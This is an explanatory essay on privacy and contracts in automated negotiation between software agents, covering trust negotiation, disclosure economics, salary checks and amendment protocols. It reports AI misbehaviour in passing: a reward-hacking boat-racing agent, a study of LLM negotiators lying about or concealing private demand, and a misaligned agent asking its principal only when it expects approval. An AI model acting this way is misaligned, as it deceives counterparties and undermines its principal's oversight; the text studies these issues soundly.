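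Yu and Winslett give each policy a separate policy that controls who can read it. In their example, a clinic lets licensed social workers see Alice's medical record if she has signed a release. A stranger who read this rule might infer that Alice has a mental or emotional problem, so the clinic lets only its employees read it. A social worker with the right credentials may then not know which ones to send, in which case the negotiation fails. Yu and Winslett consider this a reasonable tradeoff for privacy, and expect Alice to tell the social worker about the rule when she signs the release.

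### How honest software revealed Bob's income

Hiding the text of a policy doesn't help if an agent's behaviour reveals that it has one. *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough and Li, 2006) gives the example of Bob, who has a credential from the US tax authority showing his low income. He uses it to get free legal documents from a charity, and his policy is to show it only to registered nonprofits. Alice has no such credential.

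Alice and Bob both visit SwampLand, a commercial property website, which asks them to prove they have a low income. Bob's software replies that SwampLand must first prove it is a nonprofit. Alice's software has nothing to protect and no policy to send, so her negotiation fails. SwampLand can now tell that Bob has a low income and Alice doesn't, although Bob's credential never left his computer.

SwampLand has no proof, but its guess is accurate as long as Bob's software follows the protocol honestly. Kent Seamons and colleagues suggested in 2002 that software could respond as if it did not have a sensitive credential. In *Protecting Sensitive Attributes in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2002), Winsborough and Li object that Bob could then use his credential only with charities that happened to prove their status without being asked.

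Another option is for Bob to send every credential the other side is entitled to see. The other side then can't tell whether a missing credential doesn't exist or is protected. But Bob would hand over many credentials that have nothing to do with the request.

### Acknowledgement policies

Winsborough and Li's own solution is the acknowledgement policy, which they introduced in *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* (2002). The policy sets when an agent will discuss an attribute at all, and the agent's principal adopts it whether or not they have that attribute. If Alice and Bob both discuss their income only with registered nonprofits, both agents ask SwampLand for proof of nonprofit status. SwampLand learns that both consider their income private, but not what their incomes are.

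Likewise, a candidate should refuse to discuss their health with strangers even while they are well, because otherwise a first refusal would suggest that they had become ill.

The 2006 paper precisely defines a safe strategy. It describes a negotiator by a configuration G = ⟨K, E, Ack, AC⟩, where K is the negotiator's public key, E is their credentials, Ack is their acknowledgement policies and AC is their access control policies for other resources. For an opponent M, U is the set of attributes that M isn't entitled to discuss. A second negotiator, G′ = ⟨K, E′, Ack, AC⟩, differs from the first only in the credentials that prove something in U. The strategy is safe if G and G′ give identical replies to every sequence of messages that M could send. M can be a group of parties that pool what they learn.

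In the medical example, identical replies make the two groups equally likely to ask for the clause, so the employer's estimate doesn't change. In the salary check, until the figure goes to the relay, an agent for someone who would accept 70,000 must send the same messages as an agent for someone who wants 92,000.

Winsborough and Li considered two weaker definitions and rejected both. The first only stops an opponent from learning whether someone has a particular attribute. The opponent could still learn that a person has a credential from either the CIA or the NSA, without knowing which, and even that could be damaging. The second stops the opponent from ruling out any combination of attributes, but still lets the opponent learn that some combinations are very unlikely.

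An agent's answer about one attribute can reveal another. If every PhD candidate counts as a student, someone who says they aren't a student also reveals that they aren't a PhD candidate. The agent therefore has to apply the policies for both attributes before it answers. Winsborough and Li prove that a family of strategies that does this is safe. Under these strategies, the agent also chooses its next step by a fixed rule, because the order of its replies could otherwise reveal information.

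Negotiations can still leak information, because an opponent may know that people with one credential often have another, or that two people's attributes tend to match. Negotiations can also get stuck if each side's policy requires the other to go first. Cryptographic protocols can solve many such cases, and conditional disclosure devices do so in theory.

### Whether people with nothing to hide will join in

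The definition compares two negotiators with the same acknowledgement policies, so it doesn't cover what someone reveals by choosing a policy. Winsborough and Li attribute this objection to Yu and Winslett's *Policy Migration for Sensitive Credentials in Trust Negotiation* (2003). People with nothing to hide about an attribute won't bother to protect it, so anyone who does will look suspicious.

Winsborough and Li reply that most people have something to protect, and that people need to protect harmless attributes as well. If Bob protected only his income, his one refusal would stand out. To make protection the easiest choice, Winsborough and Li want whoever defines an attribute, such as the tax authority for low-income status, to publish a recommended acknowledgement policy with it. Software would fetch and apply that policy automatically, and people would have to make an effort to opt out.

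Defaults can work even if some people opt out. Suppose all 100 candidates with a medical matter keep a default medical clause, and so do 810 of the other 900. A candidate with the clause then has an 11% chance of having a medical matter, barely above the 10% for all candidates. But the employer can be sure that the 90 who removed it have none. If employers prefer those candidates, others will have a reason to remove the clause too.

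### Unravelling

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument in 1981. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to be worth 60,000, 70,000, 80,000, 90,000 or 100,000 a year to employers, and employers pay what they expect the applicant to be worth. Applicants can prove their worth or stay silent, but they can't lie.

If everyone stays silent, each applicant gets the average, 80,000. Those worth 90,000 and 100,000 do better by proving their value. The average of those still silent falls to 70,000, so the applicant worth 80,000 discloses too. The average then falls to 65,000, and the applicant worth 70,000 also discloses. Only the applicant worth 60,000 is still silent, so silence reveals their value even though disclosure is voluntary.

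*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out several conditions for the argument to hold. Applicants must have evidence that they can't fake, and employers must know that applicants have it. Disclosure must cost little, and employers must treat silence with suspicion. In any group that stays silent, someone must gain by standing out from the rest.

That last condition often fails when the person receiving the information sets the price. A buyer who proves that she values something at $50 will face a price of $50 and gain nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the equilibria range from full disclosure to none, with many degrees of partial disclosure in between.

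Minimum salaries are similar, because the employer could offer exactly the minimum that a candidate proved. Partial disclosure could help, though. The employer's best single offer, about 82,000, leaves out everyone who wants more. If those candidates could prove that their minimum was at least 83,000, the employer's best offer to them would be 91,000, and its best offer to candidates who proved nothing would still be about 82,000. But nobody can prove their minimum, so neither full unravelling nor partial disclosure is likely.

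Health information is much more exposed. A healthy candidate can get a doctor's certificate, and nearly every candidate wants the employer to think they are healthy. A medical clause that candidates can waive may therefore protect nobody. A 2008 US law bans health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, partly from concern that people would feel compelled to disclose them. An interaction contract could similarly make the medical clause impossible to waive and include no field for volunteering a certificate.

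### Proposing terms without revealing anything

The employer has the same problem if it drafts the contract. Suppose an employer with a limit of 100,000 prefers contract A, the ordinary salary check. An employer with a limit of 80,000 expects more near misses, so it prefers contract B, which adds "close" as a third possible result. A candidate who receives contract B can infer that the employer's limit is probably 80,000.

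Under Roger Myerson's inscrutability principle, from a 1983 paper on mechanism design, a party with private information never needs to reveal it through its choice of terms. Both employers could propose the same contract, C, under which the employer tells the relay its limit in confidence. The relay then follows contract A's rules if the limit is 100,000 and contract B's if it is 80,000.

Each employer gets the same outcome as before. Neither has a reason to lie to the relay, because each preferred its own contract to the other's. A candidate who would have accepted contract A from the first employer and contract B from the second can accept contract C without knowing which employer they face. A candidate might also accept some combined contracts that they would refuse if they knew the employer's limit, so hiding that limit can give the proposer more options.

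The principle only concerns what the proposal reveals. If the relay answers "close", the candidate can still tell that the rules of contract B applied. The principle also shows that employers can all propose the same contract without losing anything, but they may not do so. An employer with an unusually high limit might propose a different one to stand out, just as a healthy candidate might waive the medical clause. Contract C also has to cover every kind of employer, which could make it long and hard for a candidate to check.

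### What a pattern of offers reveals

The leaks described so far each come from one proposal or refusal, but the pattern of moves in a longer negotiation can also leak information. Irwin and Yu (2005) warned in *Preventing attribute information leakage in automated trust negotiation* that observers can infer sensitive information from how negotiators behave. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) measures this leakage for agents that bargain over a price and identifies four channels through which it occurs.

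| Channel | What an observer watches | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | How long each reply takes | Urgency, or that the agent is near its limit |
| Trajectory | The shape of the series of offers | How far the agent is from its limit |
| Concession | The size and speed of each concession | The gap between the offer and the limit |
| Convergence | The number of rounds and how the offers settle | How little room the agent has left |

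In Rani's example, Alice's agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If later increases kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017. The insurer can therefore estimate Alice's budget to within $20, even if cryptography hides the budget itself.

Rani's proposed defence adds random noise to each offer. The noise starts large and shrinks as the deadline approaches, so it doesn't disrupt the final agreement. A safety rule keeps every offer within the agent's budget.

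The test used 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three machine learning models estimated each budget from the offers, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true budget. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates of the budget | 82% to 83% | 33% to 40% |
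| Negotiations that succeeded | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the budget | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The noise therefore made estimates much less accurate, though still three to four times as good as guessing. Negotiations also took 1.43 times as long. Rani counts the higher final price as a small improvement, but a buyer like Alice would pay about $54 more.

The method also has a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, but it's weak in practice. The guarantee assumes that the safety rule uses a public ceiling, while the tests used the secret budget. By the paper's formula, the last round alone could make a given offer about 485 million times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani acknowledges that the formal figure may be large and relies mainly on the test results.

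Those results cover only passive observers, which read the offers without taking part in the negotiation. A real counterparty could make a very low offer to see how the agent reacts, or negotiate with the same agent several times and average out the noise. One observer adapted to the noisy offers and improved only from 32.5% to 34.1%, but it still couldn't choose what to ask. The noise also changes only the offers, not the timing of replies, so information can still leak through the temporal channel.

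Agents that negotiate contract terms leave the same kind of pattern. If a candidate's agent gives way quickly on how long the employer may keep the answer but concedes almost nothing on medical privacy, the employer can see that medical privacy matters more to the candidate. Adding noise is harder here, because many terms aren't numbers, and a random change could remove a protection the candidate needs.

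### Keeping secrets out of the terms

It seems better to give the agents less to negotiate, for example by offering a short menu of standard contracts. A choice from a menu of four reveals at most two bits, and a menu of one reveals nothing. Choosing between a contract with the medical clause and one without reveals at most one bit, but this could be the bit that the candidate most wants to hide. The contracts should therefore differ only in ways that have nothing to do with anyone's secrets, such as which relay they use. The drawback is that everyone has to accept clauses that only some people need, and a candidate with an unusual problem can't ask for a special clause without drawing attention to it.

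Another remedy is to settle the terms before the agent receives the data. The candidate's software could withhold the 92,000 figure from the agent until both sides have signed the contract. The agent's proposals, refusals and delays then can't depend on the figure, so nobody has to list every way they might reveal it.

However, the candidate still knows their own secrets when they instruct the agent. A candidate who is ill may tell it to insist on a medical clause. Candidates would be safer choosing the terms before they have anything to hide, for example when they join a job site. An employer could likewise choose its terms before it sets the budget for a vacancy.

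The agent also can't tell, while it negotiates, whether the terms suit the data. The candidate's minimum might be 130,000, above the range the contract allows. If the agent asks for a wider range after it receives the figure, it reveals that the minimum is outside the agreed range. Instead, it has to let the check fail and give the same message as for any other fault.

A neutral drafter can also keep the parties' secrets out of the terms, because it doesn't know them. A professional body could write the contract for salary checks, much as Winsborough and Li want the designer of an attribute to write its acknowledgement policy. But the parties give up control over the wording, and the drafter may have interests of its own. A relay operator paid by employers might write terms that suit them. The agents can still refuse a neutral draft, and a refusal can reveal as much as a request. Principals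 should therefore decide in advance whether to accept a given drafter's contracts.

The parties could also match their acceptable terms privately. Each agent sends a relay a list of the contracts it would accept, and the relay returns one that appears on both lists. Secure multi-party computation could do the same without a relay. This allows more choice than a single standard contract, without showing either side the rest of the other's list.

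But an employer can find out whether the candidate insists on the medical clause by listing only the contract without it. "No match" then means that the candidate does. With the earlier numbers, this raises the probability of a medical matter to 64%, the same as an open request would.

The rules could prevent this by requiring both lists to include the contract with the clause, and by having the relay choose at random among the matches. Suppose the employer lists both contracts. A candidate who insists on the clause always gets it, while a candidate who would accept either contract gets it half the time. On average, 90 of the 100 candidates with a medical matter and about 473 of the other 900 get the clause, so getting it raises the probability that a candidate has a medical matter only to 16%. But half of the candidates who would have done without the clause get it anyway. The agents also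 need to agree on the matching rules before they start, and those rules have to be standard, because negotiating them would raise the same problem.

For the salary check, a single standard contract from a neutral drafter is probably enough. It should include the medical clause for everyone, and both agents should accept it after a fixed delay and before they receive any figures. That leaves the decision to take part as a signal. Candidates who would accept almost any offer have little need for a salary check, so asking for one may suggest a high minimum. An employer can remove that signal by running the check with every applicant, so that no candidate has to ask.

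## Missing terms, false inputs and later changes

The salary check can still go wrong even if both agents accept a standard contract before they receive any figures and an enclave enforces every term exactly. The contract may not fit the job, one of the figures may be false, or the situation may change after both agents have signed.

### Contracts that leave something out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why real contracts are usually incomplete. People can't foresee everything, drafting more terms costs money, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on facts it can't check. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas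 arrive rotten. Parties leave some gaps deliberately, because asking for a term may reveal why they want it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same problem in AI. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, but the rule rarely covers everything they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

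People cope with gaps better because they read implied terms into a contract. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that later appears in their path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but they know their employer could charge them for the damage or fire them, and they would probably feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A longer list of rules wouldn't fully solve this, since breaking the vase might be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems need a way to consult outside norms, as people consult law and custom. They were writing before today's language models, which can often guess an implied term, although the fixed program that compares two salaries can't.

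Suppose the employer can offer the job only for four days a week and will pay at most 80,000, the same daily rate as 100,000 for five days. The candidate's minimum is 92,000 for five days, and at that daily rate they would accept 73,600 for four. But under the contract, the program compares annual pay, so it checks 92,000 against 80,000 and returns "no overlap", although anything from 73,600 to 80,000 would suit both sides. If the contract also bans offers after "no overlap", to stop employers from entering invented limits, the employer can't make the part-time offer.

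Converting every salary to full-time pay would cause the opposite mistake for some candidates, because the right answer depends on why the candidate chose 92,000. If they need that much to cover a mortgage and childcare, a four-day job at 80,000 pays too little, and "no overlap" was correct.

If the employer's agent mentions the four-day week before anyone sends a figure, the candidate's agent has three options. It could refuse to run the check, which protects the candidate's data but may lose them a good job. It could ask the candidate, who knows whether 80,000 for four days is enough but may take a day to reply. Or it could enter 73,600 at its own discretion, which is quickest, but if it guesses wrong, the candidate wastes time on an interview and the employer gets a false idea of what the candidate would accept.

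When a contract doesn't cover a case, someone needs the authority to decide what happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics that this authority should go to the party whose decisions most affect the joint gains, when the contract can't specify those decisions. In the salary check, the candidate's side should probably decide how shorter hours affect the minimum, because only the candidate knows the reason for that minimum.

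An agent's willingness to ask may also indicate how far its principal can trust it. An agent whose goals differ from its principal's loses more when the principal overrules it, so it has more reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, speculatively and with much more strategic AI systems in mind, that designers could use willingness to ask as a signal. Counting the questions wouldn't be enough, because a badly aligned agent could choose to ask only when it expected its principal to agree. A candidate who reviews an agent's record should therefore look at what the agent decided without asking.

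The contract can close this gap by requiring the employer to state the weekly hours openly, so that the candidate can set a minimum. But other gaps will appear, such as bonuses or a move to another city. A sensible default is for the agent to ask the candidate, and to refuse if the candidate hasn't replied by a deadline. The agent could make choices itself if the candidate can undo them later, but sending a figure can't be undone.

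### When a party enters a false figure

An enclave can prove which program compared the two figures, but not that either figure is true. If the answer affects only the interview, the candidate has little reason to lie. Entering 98,000 instead of 92,000 would only make them miss interviews with employers whose limits are between 92,000 and 97,000.

But the candidate sees the answer too. If they enter 98,000 and get "overlap", they know the employer can pay at least 98,000, and they can hold out for it. So the purpose term has to bind the candidate as well as the employer.

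The incentive to lie is easiest to calculate if the contract sets pay directly, at the midpoint of the two figures. Suppose the employer enters its true limit, and the candidate thinks that limit is equally likely to be any whole thousand from 90,000 to 109,000. The last column counts no deal as zero.

| Minimum the candidate enters | Chance of a deal | Average pay if there is a deal | Average gain over 92,000 |
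|---|---|---|---|
| 92,000 (the truth) | 90% | 96,250 | 3,825 |
| 95,000 | 75% | 98,500 | 4,875 |
| 98,000 | 60% | 100,750 | 5,250 |
| 101,000 | 45% | 103,000 | 4,950 |

The candidate does best by adding 6,000 to the true figure. But if the employer's limit is between 92,000 and 97,000, the lie prevents a deal both would have wanted. The employer has a similar reason to understate its limit.

The midpoint rule is therefore not incentive compatible. A rule is usually called incentive compatible if each party does best by being honest when the other party is honest. A stronger version requires honesty to be best whatever the other party does.

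Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a better rule can't fully fix this. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer of a single item, who each know only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent. Each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure has all four of the following properties.

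- It is incentive compatible, in the usual sense.
- Each party, knowing their own valuation, expects to do at least as well as by staying out.
- No outsider has to put in money.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the buyer values it less.

In the salary example, the candidate is the seller and the item is a year's work. The figures are whole thousands rather than a continuous range, and a perfect procedure can exist if only a few figures are possible. But no such procedure exists if each side's figure is equally likely to be any of the 64 values from 64,000 to 127,000. To make one work, an outsider would have to contribute an average of about 9,700 per pair, nearly all of the 10,700 that the average pair stands to gain, counting pairs that can't agree as zero.

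The theorem doesn't rule out the one-word check, because the check doesn't set the pay. But the theorem does apply to any method the two sides later use to set the pay, and that method has to give up one of the four properties, usually by missing some worthwhile deals.

The result also has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it depends on how people value money. For example, an efficient procedure can exist if the parties are risk-averse enough. This could matter for a candidate who badly needs the offer. An earlier version of the paper cites work showing that the inefficiency shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That might help a large job site, but not one candidate dealing with one employer.

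### How often language models lie about private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested models in a game where one side has a reason to lie. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller thinks each is equally likely. A high-demand buyer can gain by posing as a low-demand one, because a seller who knew the truth would ask for more.

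Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 of these negotiations against copies of themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 then classified what the buyers said about their demand. The table shows the average share of a buyer's messages in each category.

| Buyer | Truthful | False | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 48.2% | 4.0% | 47.8% |
| Low demand | 52.1% | 1.4% | 46.5% |

Outright lies were rare and came mostly from high-demand buyers, who had a reason to lie. When the classifier also read the buyers' private reasoning, it judged that high-demand buyers were trying to pass as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. The rate across all buyers was higher for more capable models, at 11.1% for the flagships and 4.5% for the weakest group. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which newer models have since overtaken.

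Agents also hid how much they expected to gain, for example by describing a very profitable offer as barely acceptable. This happened in 14.1% of turns by buyers and sellers. Among buyers, the average rate was 17.0% for OpenAI's models, 15.8% for Alibaba's and 10.1% for Google's. Liang and Xu call the labels behind these rates exploratory because no human checked them, so the comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

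The low rate of lying is only mildly reassuring for the salary check. Buyers avoided the subject in nearly half of their messages, but an agent in the salary check has to enter a number or drop out. An agent that would rather say nothing might enter a false figure instead. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time. This doesn't conflict with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because a trade was always worthwhile in this game.

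One remedy is to make someone answerable for the figure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, distinguish withholding an answer, which a company may be entitled to do, from giving a false guarantee. They want each important guarantee to identify who issued it, what it covers, how long it lasts and who is responsible for it. An employer's finance department could sign such a guarantee for the salary limit. Nobody can vouch for the candidate's minimum, so keeping the answer from affecting the pay is the better protection there.

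### Changing the terms after signing

Suppose the recruiter falls ill, and the employer wants to keep the answer "overlap" for 30 days instead of seven. The two agents could exchange a few friendly messages and still understand their agreement differently. Wang and colleagues designed their system to prevent this between companies in a supply chain. In their example, a supplier will deliver 90 units, a logistics company will carry them, and the buyer will pay after accepting them. If a road then closes, the logistics company may record a new delivery date while the buyer still judges lateness by the old one.

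In their system, each company consents to the exact text by confirming a hash that covers the parties, the terms and all the obligations. Changing any of these cancels the earlier confirmations. Each confirmation also states who gave it, in what role and for how long it is valid. Neither silence nor an "accept" in conversation creates an obligation. The software works out whose confirmation an amendment needs, so an agent can't leave out a company that might object.

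An amendment must also account for every outstanding obligation, which the software lists from its own record of the current contract. For each one, the proposal must specify, with grounds, whether the parties will carry it forward unchanged, mark it as performed, excuse it, record it as breached or waive it. The list includes obligations that aren't due yet, such as the buyer's duty to pay after acceptance, which a proposal about delivery dates could easily omit. The old contract stays in force until the software has recorded the new version and the treatment of every obligation in a single step.

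In the salary check, the employer's amendment might look like this. The compensation term is an addition for this example.

| Outstanding obligation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The employer deletes the answer within seven days | The candidate waives it, and a new obligation sets 30 days |
| The employer doesn't use the answer to set pay | Carried forward |
| The employer doesn't forward the answer | Carried forward |
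| The relay deletes both figures | Performed, with the relay's signed record as grounds |
| The employer pays compensation if it misuses the answer | Carried forward, although nothing has triggered it |

The software would reject the employer's draft if the last row were missing. But it can't check whether the relay's record is true, or whether the candidate is wise to accept 30 days.

Wang and colleagues tested this rule with agents based on a fairly small Qwen model with its reasoning mode turned off. In 50 cases that contained a trap, such as a proposal that omitted an obligation, the final record was correct 74% of the time with the rule and 32% of the time when the proposal could supply its own list. In 50 ordinary cases, each version got 30 right, so the rule didn't seem to hurt performance there. In most of the pairs where only the version with the rule succeeded, the agents without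 it had gone wrong well before the final checks. The benefit therefore came partly from the rule's feedback guiding the agents.

Results for other protections were much worse. The table shows correct outcomes in the cases with traps. Each row covers a separate set of 50 cases.

| Protection removed | Correct with full system | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the list of obligations from the record | 37 | 16 |
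| Including obligations that aren't due yet | 1 | 10 |
| Recording old and new obligations in one step | 0 | 0 |
| Requiring every affected party's signature to close | 31 | 37 |
| Those listed in rows one, three and four, and checks on where evidence came from | 30 | 41 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The reversal in the second row probably isn't, but the logs don't show whether the protection blocked legitimate progress or agents without it took unsafe shortcuts. All 40 runs in a later set failed for an unrelated reason. The agents named the wrong company in their first request for confirmation, and the test didn't let them correct it.

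In another experiment, the agents also struggled to write valid amendments, and the system accepted only one of their 62 proposals. Most of the others used treatments that didn't exist, such as postponing an obligation. The instructions gave little guidance on which treatments were available. Wang and colleagues then compared their system with one assembled from separate modules, and each reached the correct result in about 11% of 477 cases. In more than 90% of cases, the agents never attempted the action the case was meant to test.

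This is decent evidence for taking the list of obligations from the record, but weak evidence for the system as a whole. Stronger models might do better. For a contract as short as the salary one, ordinary software could fill in the list and leave the agents to choose only the treatments.

### Whether renegotiation weakens the original commitment

Letting the parties amend a contract may weaken it, because a promise deters less if everyone expects it to be changed later. For example, the ban on offers after "no overlap" removes an employer's reason to enter 75,000 when its true limit is 100,000. Suppose the employer enters 75,000 anyway, and a candidate with a minimum of 80,000 gets "no overlap". If the employer then proposes to lift the ban and offers 87,000, the candidate will agree, because they gain 7,000. An employer that expects this can go back to entering 75,000. Candidates who would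 accept 75,000 or less then lose, because the employer offers them 75,000 instead of about 82,000, and they had no say in the amendment.

Renegotiation also lets the employer apply pressure. Economists call it hold-up when one party demands better terms after the other has committed too much to walk away easily. The employer could withhold an interview unless the candidate lets it use the answer to set the pay. The candidate, who may have turned down another job by then, can refuse. The original contract then stays in force, but it doesn't oblige the employer to interview anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next, so its drafters should anticipate such demands. A request to amend the contract can also reveal private information, as the first negotiation can.

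The other answer is that renegotiation makes commitment more practical. Parties who could never change a contract would have to cover every possibility in advance or refuse to sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that it can be better to leave a contract incomplete on purpose and settle the rest when more information is available. A promise also still binds the person who made it, even if the person it protects can waive it. If the employer has to delete the answer within seven days unless the candidate agrees otherwise, the candidate is at least as well protected as under a fixed limit, provided that the employer can't pressure them into agreeing.

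The parties should probably be able to change some terms later but not others. The candidate should be able to extend the deletion date, because that term protects only them. The ban on offers after a "no overlap" result also protects other candidates by discouraging employers from entering false limits, so the two parties to one check shouldn't be able to lift it. The relay could enforce this by rejecting any amendment to the ban, although it couldn't stop the employer from phoning the candidate with an offer.
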